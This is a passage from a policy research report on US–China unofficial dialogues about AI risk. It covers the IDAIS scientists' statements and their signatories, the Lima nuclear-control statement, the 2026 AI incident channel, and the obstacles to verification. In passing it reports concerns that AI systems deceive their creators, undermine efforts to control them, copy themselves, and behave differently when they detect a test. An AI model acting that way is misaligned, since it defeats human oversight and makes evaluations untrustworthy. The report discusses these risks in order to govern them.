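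Gardels calls the Venice statement the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West, but fifteen of its signatories had already signed the Beijing statement. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting and helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

In Shanghai the scientists focused on deception, writing that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In London they focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the London statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources and no government backing would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. They wanted a legal compact, not only voluntary promises, to set the capability level at which governments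 and developers must test a model and delay its release. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears only near the end of the London statement, among future risks, and the phrase "red line" does not appear.

The group's successive statements show AI approaching limits that the group had said it must never cross. In March 2024 the scientists said no AI system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. In April 2026 they wrote that some systems could now carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks, and that some damage was likely. By then, their proposals had shifted from preventing dangerous abilities to limiting the harm.

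The scientists changed the subject largely because the cyber threat was urgent, but they may also have chosen a topic that governments would discuss. Asia Society judged in August 2026 that Chinese regulators would be more open to proposals about bad actors than to scenarios in which AI escapes control. A month after the London meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the planned official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If the scientists did choose their topic for that reason, they faced the usual trade-off between getting officials to listen and raising ideas officials had not already considered.

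The two versions of the London statement also differ on how much is at stake. The English text gives trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The proposals don't depend on these numbers, and the mistake was probably a translator's. Still, readers of the two versions got different estimates of the danger from a document meant to show that experts agreed about it.

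### Who signed, and whether anyone changed their mind

Agreement at these meetings would be stronger evidence of a shared understanding if the signatories had started out disagreeing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four meetings, which gives some idea of how much they disagreed beforehand.

| Meeting | Signatories | From Chinese institutions | Had signed an earlier statement |
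|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 19 | 4 | – |
| Beijing | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai | 32 | 15 | 21 |

At least six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two people from organisations that support the series. The share of repeat signatories rose from under half in Beijing to about two-thirds in Shanghai. Some increase was inevitable as the pool of past signatories grew, but by 2025 most signatories had already endorsed similar warnings. Another published version of the signatory lists differs by a name or two for some meetings.

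This was partly by design. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, on the day of the Oxford statement, recommends that organisers choose participants who want to solve the problem under discussion and will follow the dialogue's norms. Fynn Heide also co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The advice is sensible for holding a productive meeting, but a consensus among people chosen this way is weak evidence that the dialogue persuaded anyone. Guest and colleagues also note that some experts in China had signed public warnings about AI earlier in 2023, before any IDAIS meeting. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has often dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, signed none of the four statements.

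Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, reported "remarkable agreement" after the Beijing meeting. Agreement would probably have been much harder to reach if sceptics had taken part, as it was in the forecasting experiments.

The range of signatories has widened somewhat. Eleven people signed for the first time in Shanghai, including a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. Earlier signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Among the Western companies that build frontier models, Anthropic had one employee on the lists, Sam Bowman, and xAI had an adviser. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the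 Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not listed as a signatory.

Many of the same scientists also meet elsewhere. Singapore's government organised a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Bengio, Russell, Yao, Tse and several other IDAIS signatories on its steering committee. If several forums reach the same conclusion, it may reflect the views of one group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the existence of twelve separate dialogues might suggest.

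Even so, the scientists describe the danger in the same way. They name the same mechanisms, such as self-copying and deception, and would treat the same test results as warnings. This agreement is useful even if it changes no one's mind. An official in Beijing cannot easily dismiss loss of control as an American worry when Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, have signed a warning about it. Guest and colleagues hoped that public readouts would have this effect, so that neither country would avoid safety measures because it believed the other had no interest in them.

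Expert agreement does not affect policy until officials act on it. In both China and the United States, the people who best understand how to evaluate AI models often lack political authority, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. It names nine American offices and agencies that could contribute, but none clearly decides on evaluating or releasing models, so a scientist who wants the London proposal on testing adopted has no single office in Washington to persuade.

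### What participants reported in 2026

The public knows about the closed meetings only through people who attended them. Samm Sacks heard a sense of "shared vulnerability" in the summer of 2026, and told NPR that the talks reinforced a belief that the two countries have a lot of common ground. But according to the same report, a call by American AI companies for a global agreement to slow down was poorly received in China, which suggests that two groups can feel vulnerable to the same technology and still distrust each other's solutions.

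Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the CSIS dialogue, doubts that Track II can make up for a lack of leadership. His doubt is more persuasive than a participant's praise would be, because he has a professional interest in the success of such talks. NPR also reported that Americans tend to raise concerns about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while the Chinese are concerned with the stability of their political system and making their own hardware. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, likewise cited different perceptions of risk as a reason not to treat AI as an arms control problem.

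Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, wrote in May 2026 that a sweeping framework for cooperation was unrealistic. Xiao preferred narrow steps, such as exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and channels for reporting incidents, and warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Americans had described the same danger after the Green-Land exercise. This agreement on a specific chain of events is better evidence of a common understanding than a general phrase like "shared vulnerability", though either side could have thought of it independently.

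### Objections to holding the talks

Guest and colleagues take seriously the worry that scientists could give away technical knowledge. Work on making AI safe overlaps with work on making it powerful, so a researcher who explains a safety method may also reveal how to build a better model. Such leaks could speed up the AI race, give more people access to dangerous abilities, and lead companies to forbid their staff to attend the dialogues. The remedies are rules against sharing technical specifics, careful selection of participants, and a focus on concepts.

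These remedies have a drawback, because a rule that keeps discussion conceptual removes much of the technical evidence that participants could check for themselves. Discussing testing methods may avoid this problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to evaluate loss of control and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Knowing how to identify such models is of limited help in building more capable ones. The leak that most angered Washington in 2026, the alleged distillation of American models by Chinese companies, had nothing to do with dialogues.

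Guest and colleagues report from experience that warnings about extremely powerful AI make some listeners want their own side to have it first. They therefore suggest spending little time on military uses, which invite each side to think about winning. The Brookings–Tsinghua and Thailand talks instead spend much of their time on them. Their organisers would presumably answer that they hope to prevent accidents with military systems, which nobody can do without discussing those systems.

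Participants acknowledge that intelligence services take an interest in the dialogues. The anonymous official in the Thailand talks assumed that every meeting included somebody collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would carry it faster. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials argue the planned official talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. Both arguments hold only if each side controls what it reveals. They also do little to reduce the political risk that a spying scandal at an AI company could end the dialogues, just as spying allegations ended the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

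Chinese participants are on average closer to their government than American ones, and this may limit what they can say. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which develops advanced models with government money and, they suggest, has no clear American equivalent. Three of its leaders signed the Beijing statement. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice foreign minister. The American side has government ties too. Before travelling to Thailand, its members met Pentagon officials to discuss their plans and intended to report back.

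Closeness to government can also be an advantage. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers reported that the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically. The published accounts of the series describe no similar meeting with serving American officials. The red lines could therefore be subject to the asymmetrical transfer that Cuhadar described, since officials in Washington may distrust a proposal simply because Chinese officials welcomed it.

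Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts do not simply repeat an agreed position. In May 2026 an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead AI governance. The next day Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. Cai also said that China would not accept safety rules defined by the United States alone. That is probably close to the official view and useful for Americans to know.

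The most serious objection is that the statements may reassure people who should still be worried. A Western reader who sees a Chinese company's name on a list of signatories could conclude that the company is acting with restraint. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish and follow safety frameworks. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the July 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

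Some participants' institutions did act. In the same month as the IDAIS meeting it co-hosted, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the results of its own risk evaluations and a strategy, prepared with Concordia AI, for reducing the risks of frontier AI. Test results are better evidence than a signature because outsiders can examine them. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make clear how little influence each participant may have over their own institution, so that other participants are not falsely reassured. Newspaper readers who see only the final statement do not get this warning.

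Unofficial dialogues can also reassure governments that somebody is talking, and in this way the US–China nuclear dialogue became a substitute for official talks. Washington and Beijing held no official talks on AI risks for two years after May 2024, while the number of unofficial ones grew. No public evidence shows that either government used the unofficial talks as an excuse to avoid official ones. Still, Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed in October 2026 that approval from the top in China matters greatly for an official dialogue. Unofficial meetings cannot provide that approval, however many are held.

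## Whether AI dialogues influenced agreements between governments

People connected with Track II have given it some of the credit for three official steps between the United States and China: the 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons, the return of military talks in 2023, and the official talks on AI that began in Geneva. Both governments keep their drafts secret, so outsiders cannot follow any of these steps from start to finish. But enough dated texts and testimony exist to check who had each idea first, who could have carried it to officials, and what else might explain the result.

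### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. The presidents signed nothing, but Asia Society's 2026 study of the US and Chinese bureaucracies still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

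NPR reported that Jack Shanahan thinks Track II made the statement possible. The organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have also linked their work to it. At a Brookings (2025) event two months after Lima, a speaker said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle their participants had agreed on.

The dates do not suggest that the principle came from the dialogues. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published it in April 2024, though they had been meeting since October 2019 and may have agreed on it in private much earlier. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in July 2022, at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy repeated the promise that October. Just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie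 Glaser told Breaking Defense (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. The United States already held this position, so if Shanahan is right, the dialogues must have changed minds in Beijing.

China accepted the general principle of human control over AI weapons in a 2021 paper for UN arms talks, but not the specific nuclear commitment Washington wanted. In May 2024 the State Department was still pressing China and Russia to match the American declarations, according to TechCentral, and in June The Washington Times (2024) listed a Chinese commitment among American goals. China's government therefore seems to have changed its position between June and November, after experts at Tsinghua had accepted the principle.

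That order of events fits both the influence theory and the sceptical one. The dialogues could plausibly have influenced Beijing through Fu Ying, the founding head of the Tsinghua centre and a former vice foreign minister, who could easily have reached the people deciding the question. But experts so close to the government may instead have felt free to agree in April because they knew that Beijing had no real objection. A Chinese document from before the dialogues that opposed the commitment, or a Chinese official's account of who argued for changing course, would help to decide between the theories, but neither is public.

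Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation" and faced two obstacles. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Unofficial experts could have helped with the first obstacle by explaining in Beijing that the proposal was not meant to put China at a disadvantage, but they could do little about the second. Sullivan calls Track II valuable but no substitute for governments talking to each other. He was in charge of the negotiators, so he has an interest in crediting them, just as Shanahan has an interest in crediting the dialogues.

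MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think there was less to negotiate, because each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and the two bargained only over when and how to say so. That bargaining could still take a year. If they are right, Track II had even less to do, because neither government had to change its mind about the substance.

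The wording of the Lima statement is also some evidence of influence. The Western promise of 2022 covered every action critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, which would include the analysis of early-warning data. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, as does the point the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published seven months earlier. Their text may have shown officials a version that Beijing could accept. However, American officials were already describing their own policy in these narrower terms by May 2024, and covering only the decision is an obvious compromise when the other side will not agree to more.

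Track II almost certainly did not supply the idea. There is perhaps an even chance that it made the idea easier for Beijing to accept, and perhaps one chance in ten that, as Shanahan's claim implies, the statement would have failed without it. The strongest rival explanation is that Washington spent a year pressing for a commitment that probably required no change to Chinese forces, and that Xi found a last meeting with a departing president a convenient time to make it. Shanahan later pointed to a wider cause, presenting the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as evidence of a growing international consensus, which the dialogues could have been part of without creating it.

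A follow-up to the Lima commitment would be a better test of Track II's influence, because Chinese experts have proposed one before either government has. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, suggested extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for assessing risk, according to AI Safety in China. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are acceptable. If officials later adopt a list that experts drew up first, the evidence of Track II's influence will be stronger than it is for the Lima sentence.

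### The return of military talks

On 5 August 2022, days after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled telephone calls between Chinese and American regional commanders, annual talks with the United States on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume all three, as well as contacts between more senior officers.

Sarah Beran, the former National Security Council official, claims less for Track II than Shanahan does. She says American officials used it to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks, but she did not say that it persuaded anyone to hold them. Her account is the only public one, and it covers only what the Americans conveyed. Nobody has said publicly what the Chinese participants reported home, or whether their answers changed the American offer.

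The terms reopened channels that China had closed, so nobody needed a dialogue to think of them. The Americans may still have learned through Track II which contacts Beijing would restore first, or how senior the officers should be, and this kind of information can keep a proposal from being publicly refused.

Whether the talks resumed depended on factors outside unofficial experts' control. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet Lloyd Austin while American sanctions on Li remained. Beijing dismissed Li that October, three weeks before Woodside, which removed the problem without either government backing down on sanctions. Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had also been meeting privately since May to prepare for a summit that both leaders wanted to go well.

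American officials very likely used Track II as Beran describes, and there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that this brought the talks back noticeably sooner. The talks would probably have resumed without it. The strongest rival explanation for their return is that both leaders wanted something to announce at Woodside, and restoring existing channels was an easy choice.

Nuclear arms control is a useful comparison because the same two governments held official talks on it in the same months, in November 2023. The Express Tribune reported the following year that those talks had stalled, even though an unofficial nuclear dialogue had resumed after the pandemic. Unofficial talks existed on both subjects, but only the military contacts lasted, and Beijing's willingness explains the difference better than anything the experts did. Even the restored military channel was incomplete. In September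 2026 the two armed forces were still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

### The official talks on AI

The official record on AI mixes texts that both governments published with accounts from only one side or from a few people who were present.

| Meeting | Published by both governments | Known from one side or from attendees |
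|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | They will hold talks on AI | Chinese leaders' interest in an emergency channel |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries calling the talks constructive | Chinese delegates' dismissal of runaway AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No shared text on AI | Beijing announced a dialogue, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
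| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No known text on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions |

The Geneva talks lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a largely technical American team. The foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, supported by agencies responsible for science, industry and the internet. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. American officials had said beforehand that US policies were not up for negotiation.

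Four people who attended the U.S.-China talks told a Los Angeles Times reporter that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). This casts doubt on the idea that Track II dialogues had influenced China's position. Two months earlier, leading Chinese scientists had signed the Beijing red lines on this danger and presented them to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers had reported an enthusiastic response. The message may not have reached the foreign ministry, or the delegates may have set it aside. The delegates may also have understated what they knew. In the same article, Daniel Remler, one of the American delegates, doubts that Chinese officials were as unaware of the risks as they claimed.

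There is perhaps a one in ten chance that Track II dialogues caused the Geneva meeting, though organisers might still claim to have helped bring it about. The strongest rival explanation is that the leaders decided on it themselves. Xi and Wang Yi authorised the talks at Woodside, and Sullivan thinks they believed the talks were needed, although they felt less urgency than the Americans. The link between Geneva and the nuclear statement at Lima is also disputed. AI Safety in China describes the statement as a product of the Geneva talks, but VOV World reports a belief that the talks did not cover the question. The Japan Times describes both sides as wanting to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

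The official AI talks did not resume in the two years after Geneva, a period that was in effect a test of what unofficial talks could do without official interest. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the official talks and found them uninterested. The State Department post that had helped run the Geneva talks also disappeared. In April 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommended a leaders' summit on AI and more technical experts in unofficial dialogues. That October, participants in the digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations discussed proposals for more communication between the two governments.

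Talks between the American and Chinese governments resumed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the AI model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Within weeks, officials in Washington were discussing an emergency channel with Beijing. A meeting with the heads of America's largest banks about the banks' weaknesses had alarmed Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. MacCarthy and Schonander also call Mythos the turning point. The unofficial dialogues were active before and after April, so they cannot explain why the American position changed that month. There is perhaps a nine in ten chance that the two governments would have started talking again without them.

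After the May summit in Beijing, Trump told Fox News that guardrails were difficult to discuss between competitors, though he wanted some. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue, but the White House made no formal announcement at the time.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the best candidate for an unofficial proposal that reached an official text, because experts had recommended something like it several times. Brookings's *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published in January 2024, suggested sharing information about AI incidents and near-misses, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed communication mechanisms for incidents on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026)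 went further and suggested that agencies in both countries name emergency contact points. The governments announced their channel about three weeks later.

Xiao's proposals came too late to be the source of the idea. According to the Los Angeles Times article, Xi and Wang Yi already seemed convinced at Woodside in 2023 that the two governments needed something like a red telephone for AI. Two days before Xiao's May article appeared, a senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted to set up a channel. Bessent then worked on it in his talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, which were mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of that meeting in one sentence.

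Experts had also given conflicting advice. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a crisis mechanism, but in July MacCarthy and Schonander dismissed the idea as more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase and urged a modest exchange of technical methods instead. With so many proposals in circulation, whatever the governments chose would have matched somebody's advice, so a match is weak evidence of influence. The same problem weakens claims about unofficial security meetings in Asia.

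The September summit ended with no signed AI agreement, but each government published a list of outcomes. The Chinese list includes plans for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and for a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet is almost the same, but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's English list does not use it.

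Neither list defines an incident or specifies what one government must tell the other. Xiao had suggested five kinds of event: major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious cyber events involving AI, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If the official texts had contained these categories, that would be good evidence that they drew on Xiao's suggestion, because two groups are unlikely to choose the same five independently. But the governments adopted only the general idea, which their leaders had discussed before.

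Unofficial experts may have made the channel more familiar to the officials who worked on it, but there is perhaps only a 20% chance that they affected the September text. The strongest alternative explanation is that Mythos gave both governments a reason to revive an idea that their predecessors or leaders had already considered.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one government's account of the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but he had used almost the same phrase at the Shanghai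 AI conference in July, so it is not evidence of a new commitment on weapons.

Bessent gave several differing descriptions of the agreement. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which, taken literally, would rule out the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. He also said no major military operation should begin without human involvement, a rule that neither country is known to have considered breaking. His remarks do not make clear which version the two leaders accepted, or whether Xi would describe the agreement the same way.

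The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that humans should oversee or control AI weapons, so their principle may have reappeared in Shenzhen. But the United States had also been promoting human oversight of military AI since 2023, through a declaration that 55 countries had endorsed, according to Camp and Bachman. Track II may have made the subject easier to raise, but the Lima statement and existing American policy seem enough to explain what Bessent described.

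### Unofficial proposals in official texts

The general ideas from unofficial talks appear in official agreements much more often than the specific ones:

| Unofficial proposal | In a text both governments published? | Earlier official source |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes, 2024 | American, British and French promise, 2022 |
| Communication about AI incidents | Yes, 2026 | Leaders' discussions at Woodside, 2023 |
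| Named categories of AI incident | No | None known |
| Standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents | No | American officials wanted to exchange testing methods by 2024 |
| Red lines on self-copying and deception | No | None known |
| Human control over AI weapons | None known, only Bessent's account | American policy and declaration |

Both proposals that became official had earlier official sources, and the two with no known official source have not been adopted. This is close to what the sceptical theory predicts. But the table is a poor measure of smaller effects. For example, a Chinese official who had read the Tsinghua glossary may have understood an American proposal more quickly, and no published text would show it.

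The official dialogue could use such work. Triolo expected the first meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Officials would save time by using the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary's method of comparing how each government's agencies use a word, though the glossary does not settle what counts as a frontier model. The incident channel still needs rules on when to call and what to say, and Xiao's list is an early proposal for when to call. If officials adopted its categories, or recorded that they had rejected them, that would be the first clearly documented link between an AI dialogue and a decision by both governments.

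## Which conditions for success hold for frontier AI

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 still has no public rules, although experts have proposed many. Whether the governments adopt any of them depends mostly on circumstances outside the experts' control. The nuclear and regional cases suggest nine conditions that make it easier for rival states to agree on a confidence-building measure and keep to it. Nobody has shown that any of these conditions is necessary, because there were few successes and several conditions usually held at once. They are still a useful checklist, since frontier AI meets some of them and fails others.

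| Condition | An earlier case | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants can reach officials | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Partly holds |
| Leaders want an agreement | India and Pakistan, 2004–07 | Holds for now |
| A cheap, narrow measure suits both sides | Notice of missile tests | Holds |
| The stronger side gains too | Israel saw no gain in nuclear talks | Partly holds |
| Local elites treat the idea as their own | Opponents called Arab–Israeli cooperation a Western project | Partly holds |
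| The state controls the dangerous activity | Armies own their missiles | Mostly fails |
| The law lets people share what they know | Seismologists worked near the test sites | Partly holds |
| Each side can check the other alone | Radar shows a missile launch | Mostly fails |
| There are years to spare | Missile notice came 14 years after the first workshops | Fails |

### Access and a political opening

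Unofficial experts on AI can reach officials in both countries, though not always those who could carry out a technical proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the Americans on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he set out his aims for the talks on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs one of the unofficial dialogues. But Asia Society notes that his staff is small and that the Treasury has not traditionally been a major player in AI. Most of the government's expertise in testing models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, because he had worked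 for Anthropic. A contact who loses their post is of little use to a dialogue, as with Durrani in Pakistan.

China has a similar split. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the foreign ministry would probably coordinate the talks but lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has more of that expertise and is close to the senior leadership.

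The political opening is the widest since AI reached the US and Chinese governments' agenda. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December. In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. India and Pakistan had a similar opening from 2004 to 2007 and used it to agree on three nuclear measures, but it closed after Musharraf lost power and gunmen attacked Mumbai. The AI opening could be just as short. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the official talks that began in Geneva did not continue after the previous change of president.

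Both governments also want some of the same measures, and these would require them to give up little. The seven former officials in Kimmel's poll gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value for both groups, the leading topics also included chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and risks from non-state actors. Neither government plans to help terrorists grow pathogens, so neither would give up anything it wants by agreeing to measures against it. Giving notice of missile tests had the same advantage.

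### What the stronger side would gain

India refused limits that would have ended its superiority in conventional forces, and Israel would not negotiate over its nuclear weapons while the region was hostile. The United States is in a comparable position on AI. In September 2026 Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). That month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government with these views would rather race while China holds back than have both countries hold back, so no Chinese assurance would persuade it to show restraint.

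The American lead is shrinking, however. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by October. Benchmarks are a crude measure, and the figures leave out unreleased models. A smaller lead could push Washington either way, since it would have less to lose from mutual limits but also less room to slow down without falling behind. Beijing may prefer to wait. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from behind, and sees this as the closest parallel to AI. If that is right, both governments will become more willing to discuss limits as the gap closes, whatever the experts do.

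The United States would face some dangers from Chinese AI even if American models were far better. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their models, and users can remove the safeguards, so a terrorist in Ohio could misuse one. The United States therefore has its own reason to want Chinese developers to test their models for abilities that would help terrorists, and this is the clearest benefit that cooperation offers the side that is ahead.

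Openness also carries risks for both sides. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that a country that reveals its level of AI ability may show a rival where to invest, which weaknesses to attack or when it can safely take more risk. It is unclear whether openness makes the race more dangerous. Guest and Williams compare two formal models of rival developers. In the older one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in the newer one it does so only when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

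Kaye found that ideas spread further when local elites see them as serving their own interests. AI meets this condition better than most Track II subjects, because China and the United States each took up the problem for their own reasons. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, Elmgren and Koh write, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". In Washington, Claude Mythos prompted an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary government testing of powerful models.

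Vocabulary is a greater obstacle in Washington. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Trump administration has avoided the word "safety". Vice-President JD Vance has said that nobody will win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". A proposal titled "best practices for super intelligence" might be better received there than the same text presented as AI safety. American experts may therefore need to use different terms when they report home than they used with their Chinese counterparts.

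### Private companies and secret tests

A government can keep a promise to give notice of missile tests because its own army owns the missiles and decides when to test them. In the United States, private companies build the frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let CAISI test theirs, but only under voluntary agreements. The June order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. American diplomats can therefore promise to pass on what they know about an incident, but not that they will learn of it in time.

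The US government can block access to an AI model within days. On 12 June it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. Officials later lifted the restriction on Fable. The episode, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe, does not show that the government could also require a company to report an accident to China.

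Beijing has more control over its developers than Washington has over its own. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing that China has built over four years. The system began as a way to control online information, and it holds companies accountable mainly for their models' public output. Neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

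Scientists from both countries may discuss published research freely, which covers much of what they say at conferences. The limits are tighter on unpublished work and on officials. Export controls cover advanced chips and, for a time, covered the Anthropic models. Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Under the June order, American agencies will use a secret benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories test Anthropic's models at Top Secret level. So an American official could agree with a Chinese one that dangerous models need special care but be forbidden to say which models those are.

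*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the US government kept chip controls out of its proposal for incident alerts. Sheehan favours this separation, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Sheehan argues that if Beijing could earn chips by promising safety measures, it would treat safety as a concession and carry out the measures half-heartedly. The separation is sensible, although Chinese delegates in Geneva turned the discussion to export controls anyway and may do so again.

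### Fourteen years, or one

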